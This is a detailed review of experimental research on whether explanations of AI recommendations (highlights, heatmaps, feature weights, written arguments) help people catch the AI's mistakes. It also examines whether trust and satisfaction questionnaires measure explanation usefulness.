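Experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help people catch mistakes. In several large experiments, people who saw explanations accepted at least as many mistaken recommendations as people who saw none. In a few others, explanations helped. The best-known experiments, from 2017 to 2023, used classifiers and simple statistical models, and the explanations were mostly highlighted words, heatmaps, numerical weights or short texts.

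### Where explanations failed

Early studies often reported that people made better decisions with explanations, but the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Those people would have done best by accepting every AI recommendation, so any explanation that led them to accept more of them would have raised their accuracy.

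To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI gave wrong recommendations for eight reviews in each set (84% accuracy) and seven law questions (65%).

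One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted either the words that most supported the AI's answer or the words that supported each possible answer. The researchers found no automated method that could explain the law questions, so one of them wrote one- or two-sentence arguments with the help of a test-preparation book.

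On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlights for the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did in any of the tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. People who saw the case for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions they did worse when it was wrong. People did not do significantly better with highlights a researcher had picked by hand than with LIME's, so LIME's choice of words was probably not the main problem.

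Showing people exactly how a model works can also make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the predicted price.

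The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to produce an obvious mistake. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, which made it far too high. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high, to match ordinary American housing.

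The result was similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which, unlike an invented one, had an actual price to compare with people's estimates. People who saw the model's weights made larger errors about the apartment's price than people who saw only the prediction, and people who had no model at all made the smallest errors. Those who saw the weights of the simplest model were the best at guessing what it would predict, yet they corrected it less.

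Participants in both studies were online workers with little at stake. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians instead. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases without AI served as a baseline (HealthDay, 2023).

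Six cases came with AI predictions, some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps that marked areas of the chest X-ray.

The standard model raised accuracy over the baseline by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations the loss was 2.3 points smaller, but this difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit, but it makes it unlikely that heatmaps of this kind would undo most of the harm from a biased model.

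A heatmap shows a clinician where to look, but she still has to judge whether the marked area is a sign of pneumonia. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which heatmaps also added little, possibly for this reason. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. Because everyone went through the conditions in the same order, even that small gain could come from looking at the scans again. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

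### Where explanations helped

Book reviews were an exception in Bansal and colleagues' results. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw highlights for its answer were correct about 5% more often than people who saw only its confidence score.

The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, since most people working alone got the same reviews right. Participants saw the AI fail on easy cases and may have learned to ignore it. In a sample of written answers about how they used the AI, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the law task.

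However, everyone received feedback after each review, so people who saw no highlights had the same chance to learn that the AI was unreliable. Learning from feedback therefore does not explain the difference between the groups. The highlights may have helped readers who already suspected a mistake by showing them how weak the AI's evidence was. The task included only eight mistakes, so one or two unusual reviews could also have produced the gain.

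*Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) reports a stronger result, from an experiment that Reiter cites as an example of a task-based test. A classifier predicted whether a company's share price would be higher or lower after ten business days, using 23 measures such as recent returns and the price-to-earnings ratio. Participants saw a prediction about an unnamed company, either alone or with a chart, a written explanation, or both. They then decided whether to buy or avoid the stock, trying to make as much money as possible.

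The written explanations significantly helped people judge whether the classifier's predictions were accurate. Simply accepting more predictions would not have helped much, because the classifier was right only 58.5% of the time.

These explanations also differed in content from highlights that support the AI's answer. For each measure, Biran and McKeown calculated two quantities:

effect = weight × value for this stock

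importance = weight × average value among training examples with the predicted outcome

A measure's effect is how far it pushed this prediction, while its importance is how far it usually pushes predictions of that kind. Suppose a measure has a weight of 2 and averages 0.5 among stocks that rose, so its importance is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If its value for this stock is only 0.05, its effect is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The classifier has predicted a rise without one of the usual signs of a rise, and the explanation lists this as missing evidence. It lists measures that pushed against the prediction as counter-evidence.

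Readers of such an explanation therefore learn about the prediction's weaknesses as well as its support. That may be why the explanation worked, although the experiment did not compare it with one that gave only supporting evidence.

### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

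Outperforming the better of the two is a demanding test, and a null result for accuracy is weak evidence of how many mistakes people caught. Bansal and colleagues also found no change in accuracy, even though explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), compared recommendations with and without explanations and found that adding explanations had no effect on performance.

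The best summary of more recent work is Raees and Papangelis's review of studies up to 2025 that measured how appropriately people relied on AI. They found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five, and had no explicit effect in six. The interventions were of all kinds, not only explanations, and the count gives small and large effects the same weight. The 2026 experiments by Benk and Miller and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* have not changed the overall evidence much, since neither showed that explanations help people catch more mistakes.

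The averages combine tasks where an explanation could expose a mistake with tasks where it could not. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how these two kinds of task differ.

### Whether the user can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. It does not have to describe how the AI reached that answer.

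In a large maze with several possible exits, finding the right one takes a long time. But if an AI draws a route to the exit it recommends, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A cited passage can help in the same way. If an AI answers that a medicine is unsafe during pregnancy and quotes the leaflet, the user can read the leaflet and see whether it supports the answer.

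A list of feature weights doesn't let people check whether a recommendation is correct. If a loan model's explanation shows that income raised an applicant's score and existing debts lowered it, the bank officer learns what affected the score, but not whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld think most tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever the explanation.

This account fits the apartment experiments well. Anyone who saw the weights could check the model's arithmetic, but doing so would not reveal the mistake. The arithmetic was correct, and the mistake was in the rule, which gave a third bathroom the same value as the first.

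The account also explains why highlighted words help so little with short reviews. To check whether the AI has judged a review correctly, the user has to read it, which is the whole task. Checking the AI's answer to a maze, by contrast, is much quicker than solving the maze.

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses Robbins's argument that explanations are useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to state rules for making it. For example, we can tell whether someone is a good driver even though we cannot write down exactly how to drive.

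The reply seems right, and it preserves the idea that people can use explanations to check recommendations. But Robbins's starting point still matters for experiments, because a participant who cannot recognise a bad reason will not benefit from seeing one.

The written arguments for the law questions did not help people catch mistakes, even though people could in principle have checked them, since each question contained everything needed to answer it. Only 2% of the sampled participants in that task described using an explanation to validate the AI's answer. Even when people can check an argument, doing so can take too much effort.

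The other is the stock experiment, where nobody could verify a ten-day share price forecast in advance. The explanations still improved decisions by helping people tell stronger predictions from weaker ones. The claim that explanations help only through verification is therefore too strong, unless "verify" includes noticing that the evidence is weak.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. On this view, someone who accepts an AI's mistake may have decided that looking for mistakes wasn't worth the effort.

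In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The first study varied the difficulty of the mazes. When the mazes were hard, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the recommendation. When the mazes were easy, the explanation made little difference, because people could solve them without it.

The next two studies varied how hard the explanation itself was to use, and overreliance fell when the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. In the fourth study, a larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The fifth measured how much people valued different explanations by having them choose between amounts of money and amounts of effort.

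The researchers changed difficulty and pay directly, so these studies are better evidence about causes than a comparison of unrelated experiments. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a line that crosses a wall is certainly wrong. A doctor may spend ten minutes checking a diagnosis and still be unsure.

People can have little incentive to check an AI's recommendations, as the payments in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks show. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct decision, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 42 of the 50 reviews right and earned $2.10, compared with $3.40 for catching six of the eight mistakes and making no new ones. Earning the extra $1.30 would have taken around 14 minutes of reading, at about 17 seconds a review.

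Unsurprisingly, then, many people did not check. It is harder to see why the explanations made people accept more of the AI's mistakes. If they had ignored the explanations as not worth their time, they would have done as well as the group that saw only the confidence score.

One reason may be that people used the highlights to save effort. In the sampled answers, 29 people said the explanations helped them skim the text, while only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted words supported the wrong answer, so people who skimmed them saw a biased selection of the text. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism, where a reader might stop at the highlighted opening.

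In their pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers weakened this effect. The researchers then tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. As they had hoped, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Some participants may have become suspicious of the AI without being able to find the right answer themselves.

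People may also feel that they have checked when they have not. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites experiments in which participants believed they understood an explanation and became overconfident, in one case even though the explanation contained no useful information. This is a problem for the cost-benefit account, which depends on people knowing roughly what they gain by checking. An explanation can make checking seem unnecessary without reducing its actual benefit.

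The account also raises the question of what should count as overreliance. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who discussed explainable AI on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, imagines someone who accepts an AI's advice after correctly judging that the AI is more likely to be right than they are. If the advice turns out to be wrong, most researchers would count this as overreliance. In the discussion that followed, Gelman compared accepting the advice to betting at even odds that a die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is a good bet even if the die lands on 5.

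Wrong AI recommendations harm patients when users accept them, so an evaluation has to count these cases. But accepting a wrong recommendation is sometimes a sensible decision under uncertainty, and in those cases more care would not have prevented the mistake. To find out which mistakes users could have caught, the experimenter needs to know what information they had.

### When the user knows something the system does not

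Reiter's doctor can see a fever that is missing from the record, but participants in most of the experiments above had no information that the AI lacked. They read the same review or law question as the AI, and those in the stock experiment did not even know the company's name.

In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2022), participants estimated house prices with the help of a model, and some also saw a photograph of the house that the model did not use. With the photograph, people and the model together did better than either did alone. The result shows that people can use information a model lacks to correct it. However, the experiment varied the photograph rather than the explanation, so it does not show whether an explanation would have helped people use what they saw.

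The apartment experiments come closer to that question, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not design them for it. All participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, but the simplest model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. People who saw its weights could therefore see that the single bedroom had not affected the model's price, just as the doctor can read that the system found no high temperature.

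These people corrected the model less than people who saw only its prediction, although they should have been in the best position to correct it if Reiter is right. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted them from the apartment's strange layout.

They tested this in their fourth experiment, with 800 new participants. Half saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with advice to take this into account. The message led people to move further from the model's inflated prices, and among those who received it, people who saw the model's weights no longer did significantly worse than the others. Participants already knew how many bedrooms and bathrooms the apartment had, but many needed a prompt to connect this with the prediction.

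However, the message did not depend on the weights. It identified which fact to consider, and it worked for people who had seen no explanation. A hospital system could give a similar warning when a patient is unlike those in its training data, but it cannot warn about a fever that nobody has recorded.

Reiter's explanation may still work better than the weights did. It names the missing symptom in a sentence, so the doctor doesn't have to infer from a formula what the system left out. She also knows from her training that a fever matters to the diagnosis, whereas an online worker may be unsure how much a third bathroom is worth. To test this, an experimenter would show doctors a fact that the system lacks and compare an explanation that mentions the gap with one that doesn't. The test would need to include cases where the fact makes no difference, since a doctor who rejected every diagnosis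 with a gap would not be telling good diagnoses from bad ones.

### Making users decide first

If people accept mistakes because they do not engage with the case, one remedy is to make them engage. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing, with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 participants. The three designs required participants to make their own decision before seeing the recommendation, to wait for it, or to ask for it.

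Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, though only slightly according to Miller, and did not significantly improve task performance. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

If people became less willing to accept advice, right or wrong, we would expect overreliance to fall without a gain in performance. That would be a change in response bias (c) rather than in discrimination (d′). Berger and colleagues' finding that people mostly stick to their first answers also supports this explanation.

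Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment is more encouraging. Its 1,000 participants estimated the price of every apartment before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's weights did not correct its predictions for unusual apartments significantly less than people who hadn't seen them. Making an estimate first may have led participants to look at the layout before the numbers could distract them.

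The third experiment also dropped a step from the first two, in which participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. That guess may have pulled their estimates towards the model. The fourth experiment left out the guess too, but didn't ask for estimates first, and people who saw the weights did worse again unless they received the warning. This makes it more likely that estimating first helped, though no experiment in the series changed only whether participants estimated first.

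Even if deciding first works, it takes more time. A radiologist who must read every scan before seeing the AI's opinion loses most of the time the AI could save. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the AI's opinion only after the person's initial answer, or explaining it only when the two disagree. Explaining only disagreements would take less time, but it wouldn't help when the person and the AI have made the same mistake.

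### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks these remedies don't solve the main problem. A system that delays its recommendation still justifies one answer, which the user must accept or reject. He proposes that systems for difficult, important decisions should often give no recommendation and instead provide evidence for and against whichever options the user wants to consider, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

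His example is the diagnosis of a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system narrows them to three and leaves the choice to the doctor. If she considers basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the findings that support it, including the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding. It also lists the findings that count against it, such as the asymmetric shape and the itching. She can look at the evidence for the other two diagnoses in the same way.

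Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. An explanation that only supports the AI's answer provides none of that evidence.

Miller argues for a position but does not test it. He reports that more than 100 audience members at a talk preferred a friend who comments on their ideas, while only three preferred one who tells them what to do. But these preferences are poor evidence of what helps people decide, especially as Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that worked best. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than judging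 one recommendation.

Existing experiments partly test Miller's view that users need to see both sides. Biran and McKeown's explanations included counter-evidence and helped people judge the predictions, which supports this view. Bansal and colleagues' highlights for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy, but participants also saw a recommendation, so they could still fixate on it. Benk and Miller's participants who explored alternative interpretations without a recommendation were not significantly more accurate than the other groups. However, the word task required no professional knowledge, so it may not show whether this design would help a dermatologist.

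A system that makes no recommendation can still make mistakes. The program that narrows seven diagnoses to three may leave out the right one or list a harmless feature as evidence of cancer. Doctors cannot reject a recommendation they never received, so Reiter's test needs a different measure here. The experimenter could include cases in which the system drops the correct diagnosis or presents misleading evidence, and count how often doctors still diagnose the patient correctly.

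## Asking users whether they trust a system or like its explanations

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, whereas testing whether people catch mistakes requires cases with known answers, comparison groups and many judgements. Trust is also an attitude, so asking people about it seems an obvious way to find out whether an explanation has built it.

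### The scales

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often is older than the current interest in explanations. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) described how they developed it in a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and a journal version followed in 2000. Users rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust and five express distrust.

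*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents scales written specifically for explainable AI, including one for trust in the system and one for satisfaction with the explanation. Users rate how much they agree with a series of statements. The examples below use the wording of *Features of Explainability* (2022), an experiment that adapted both scales to an app.

| Scale | Sample statements |
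|---|---|
| Trust (Jian and colleagues) | "The system is deceptive"; "I am wary of the system"; "I am confident in the system" |
| Trust (Hoffman and colleagues) | "The outputs of the app are very predictable"; "I can count on it to be correct all the time"; "I like using the system for decision making" |
| Satisfaction (Hoffman and colleagues) | "The explanation of how the app works is satisfying"; "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the app" |

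Researchers score the Jian scale in two ways. Some reverse the five distrust items, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 answers. Others keep separate averages for trust and distrust. A user who answers 6 to every item expresses strong trust and strong distrust at once, which separate averages would show. Her combined average is 4.33, close to the 4.0 of someone who answers 4 throughout and has no strong feelings either way.

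Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. In the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), expert reviewers call the analysis behind the scale non-standard. Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian's questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched interactions with both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers acceptably, while a single score fitted them poorly. Scharowski and colleagues argue that distrust is more than an absence of trust. A doctor might have confidence in a system's routine diagnoses and still be wary of it.

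The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes isn't conclusive. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), trust and distrust scores from a German version of the scale had a correlation of −0.6, but both scores contained a good deal of random error, which weakens correlations. Researchers estimate this error with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer the items of a scale consistently. It was 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust. Dividing −0.6 by the square root of 0.73 × 0.68 corrects for the error and gives about −0.85, so in that study the two were nearly opposites. People may also respond differently to negative statements whatever their topic, which could by itself make distrust look like a separate attitude. Researchers can report both averages without settling whether the two attitudes are separate.

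Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) that the scale also skews answers towards the positive end. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, although comparing two groups who filled in the same questionnaire can still be informative. Researchers also often reword the items, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes.

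Hoffman and colleagues did more to check their satisfaction scale than most researchers who write their own questions. They asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers in explainable AI whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary, and converted the answers to a score between −1 and +1. Computer scientists averaged 0.60 and participants with doctorates 0.43, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. These figures are lenient because "useful" counted in a statement's favour as well as "essential". Cronbach's alpha was high, at 0.86.

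The statement that the explanation contains irrelevant details was dropped from the questionnaire because many people found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement lowered the explanation's score, so someone who agrees with everything out of politeness or haste now gives the explanation the highest score.

Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but with eight people it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had made the bad explanations sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. Even if the scale can identify explanations like these, one that is fluent, detailed and wrong might still score highly.

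### What a high score is evidence for

A high trust score is reasonable evidence that someone is willing to use a system, and a high satisfaction score is evidence that they feel they understand it, which is how Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction. Both can matter a great deal to whoever introduces the system.

Users' ratings of their trust in a system or their liking for its explanations don't measure whether they are right about the system. The hotel review classifier that Schemmer and colleagues used was correct 86% of the time, so an informed user should disagree with a questionnaire item saying she can count on it to be correct all the time. If an explanation leads her to agree, her trust score goes up because she has come to believe something false.

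Some items also have little to do with accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale includes one about whether the user likes the app and one about whether it works quickly, so a faster server could raise the score.

### Reiter's question about ratings

Reiter asks whether researchers can reliably estimate scrutability and trust simply by having people read explanations and rate them on these qualities. Rating is the most popular way to evaluate computer-generated text, and he hopes for methods that are "cheap but reliable". He also asks whether someone should check the explanations for accuracy first.

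A rating is about as direct a measure of trust as possible, though a person who has only read an explanation hasn't yet had to act on the system's advice. When users rate scrutability, they are predicting whether the explanation would help them notice a mistake, and they may be wrong. They make the same kind of prediction when they answer the satisfaction item on judging when to trust the app.

Earlier studies gave reason to doubt people's judgments of their own performance. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Green and Chen in which people who felt more confident in their performance did worse, and a finding by Lai and Tan that people cannot accurately estimate how well they have done. A proper test of explanation ratings requires an experimenter to collect ratings and count caught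 mistakes for the same explanations, as Buçinca and colleagues did.

### Ratings and performance on the same task

Two online experiments used 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time.

The AI came with two kinds of explanation, which the researchers call inductive and deductive. The inductive explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and participants had to infer from these examples what the plates had in common. The deductive explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, such as avocado and bacon. Either kind could expose a mistake. If the list included bacon but the plate held only beets and apples, the AI had misread the picture. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with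 barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the plate with the four examples could see this.

The first experiment used a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the real decision. The researchers told 183 participants how much fat each plate contained and asked them to guess what the AI would decide. Explainable AI studies often use such prediction tasks, on the theory that someone who can predict a system understands it. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 12 plates and the other kind for another 12, and rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5.

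In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked without AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 also saw explanations. Those 65 again judged 12 plates with each kind of explanation.

| | Similar plates (inductive) | List of ingredients (deductive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing what the AI will decide** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
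| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the fat content** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real one. People who guessed the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar plates, while people who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients. The guesses were equally accurate with both explanations, even though one was much better for catching mistakes in the real task.

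Even in the real task, trust and preference also did not predict which explanation would help people catch more mistakes. Participants caught 63% of the AI's mistakes when it showed similar plates and 48% when it showed ingredients, but 65% said they trusted the AI more when it showed ingredients, and 68% said it was more helpful. They felt they understood the AI about equally well with both explanations.

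Because there were only two possible answers, these figures can be converted into the measures from signal detection theory. Discrimination (d′) was about 1.10 with the similar plates and 0.83 with the ingredients, and response bias (c) was about −0.22 and −0.46, respectively. With the ingredients, participants were worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones and more willing to accept both. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that the trust ratings tracked how readily people accepted recommendations rather than how well they judged them.

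Trust ratings did match overall accuracy when explanations were compared with no explanations. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they made more correct decisions overall (74% against 68%, with 46% for people working alone). Buçinca and colleagues do not report the share of mistakes caught by the group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped people catch mistakes.

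The experiment compared two explanations on one task, and each participant saw only about three mistakes per explanation. It shows that ratings can rank explanations in the wrong order, but not how often they do. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably not due to chance.

They suspect that mental effort explains why participants preferred the examples when guessing the AI's decisions but the list of ingredients when judging fat content. People who guessed the AI's decisions had to study the explanations, and they found the ingredients more demanding than the examples. People who judged the fat content could skim or ignore the explanations.

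In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them think harder. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Many said this explanation made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with more of the AI's errors when they saw it. So they also misjudged which explanation helped them.

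This matters for Reiter's proposal because someone who reads explanations in order to rate them pays close attention, like the people in the proxy task, whereas a doctor on a busy ward may glance at the screen and move on. Ratings from careful readers may therefore not predict what users will later say about the explanation, let alone how many mistakes they will catch.

### Explanations with no content

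If ratings measured how useful an explanation is, an explanation with no information in it should score badly. Psychologists call such explanations placebic, a term that goes back to an experiment on everyday interaction published by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in 1978. In a small 2019 study, Eiband and others tested placebic explanations in a prototype app that recommended food. They found that these explanations raised trust and users' sense that they understood the app about as much as real ones did.

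Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, set out to show that almost any coherent explanation makes users more satisfied than none. Online workers practised chess puzzles about two tactics, the fork and the pin. When they made a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the best one. One group got no explanation. Another got placebic explanations, which told them only what they could have inferred from the recommendation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The last group got actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help and rated nine statements about their satisfaction and the quality of the explanations.

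The prediction failed. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, and the people without explanations were, if anything, slightly more satisfied with the agent. The researchers think the explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They still write in their abstract that they demonstrated both claims. They also conclude that users find empty and useful explanations equally satisfying, but with about 30 people in each group, finding no significant difference is weak evidence for that.

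Performance did depend on the explanations' content. The researchers scored each puzzle as 1 divided by the square root of (moves × seconds). On the test puzzles, people who had seen useful explanations averaged 0.129, equivalent to finding the two correct moves in 30 seconds. Those who had seen empty explanations averaged 0.102, equivalent to 48 seconds. The group without explanations fell in between and did not differ significantly from the group with useful ones. These figures need some caution because they leave out the 44% of test attempts that people abandoned, spent too long on or filled with mistakes.

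Even so, participants rated the explanations that taught people something no higher than the empty ones on the questionnaire, including when asked about their explanatory power. Beginners may not know what a good explanation of chess looks like. But the agent's advice was always good, so the experiment measured learning rather than whether participants could catch mistaken recommendations.

People do not accept every explanation. Shymanski and colleagues mention a study by Nourani and others in which explanations that went against users' expectations made the system seem less accurate. An empty explanation does not have this effect because it contains nothing that could look wrong.

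Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Reiter's suggestion to check explanations for accuracy first therefore seems right, because readers can't be expected to do this while they fill in a questionnaire.

### When trust ratings and behaviour come apart

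Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), measured trust and reliance after every recommendation and varied whether the recommendation was accurate. Their 218 participants rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, after seeing each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score from 0% to 100%. The algorithm's score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of six graduate students in organisational psychology.

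Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed English skills lowering the score of an applicant whose CV said she was fluent. The researchers intended participants to notice such mismatches, so the experiment gave explanations a fair chance to expose mistakes.

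After each applicant, participants answered the question "How much do you trust the algorithm?" on a five-point scale. The researchers measured reliance as the distance between the participant's score and the algorithm's. A smaller distance meant more reliance.

People responded to the errors even though they didn't know which scores were wrong. Their trust averaged 2.97 after accurate scores and 2.53 after inaccurate ones. They moved about 15 points away from accurate scores and 27 points away from inaccurate ones. People who reported more trust also stayed closer to the algorithm, with a correlation of −0.52 between trust and distance, so trust ratings were a fairly good indicator of how much a person would rely on the system.

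Explanations made people worse at correcting the algorithm's errors, but this showed up only in their behaviour, not in their ratings of trust or understanding. Whether people saw explanations had almost no relation to how much they trusted the algorithm (a correlation of −0.04), and explanations increased felt understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Yet explanations also kept people closer to the algorithm's scores when those scores were wrong, while making little difference when the scores were right.

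Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that explanations would help people notice errors. After that prediction failed, they found the harm in an exploratory analysis. The harm was small, but the finding agrees with larger experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The errors came in a block of three and all ran in the same direction, so the experiment may not represent systems that make occasional, varied errors.

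Participants may have taken the mere presence of a chart as a sign that the system was sound, or felt that they understood the score and didn't examine it further. The researchers consider both possibilities, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

### The case against measuring trust

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, argue that researchers should stop judging explanations by how much trust they build. They trace the habit to earlier recommender and expert systems, whose developers understood how their software worked and judged explanations by whether they persuaded a sceptical public to accept it. With neural networks, developers often don't know why a model gives its answers, so an explanation that makes people comfortable with the model may be premature.

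Davis and colleagues' main objection is that trust should grow as people use a system and find it reliable. A designer who optimises an explanation for trust can make people trust the system without the experience that would justify it. They compare this to "metric hacking", which means improving a number without improving what it was supposed to measure. The results with empty and misleading explanations suggest that the worry is realistic.

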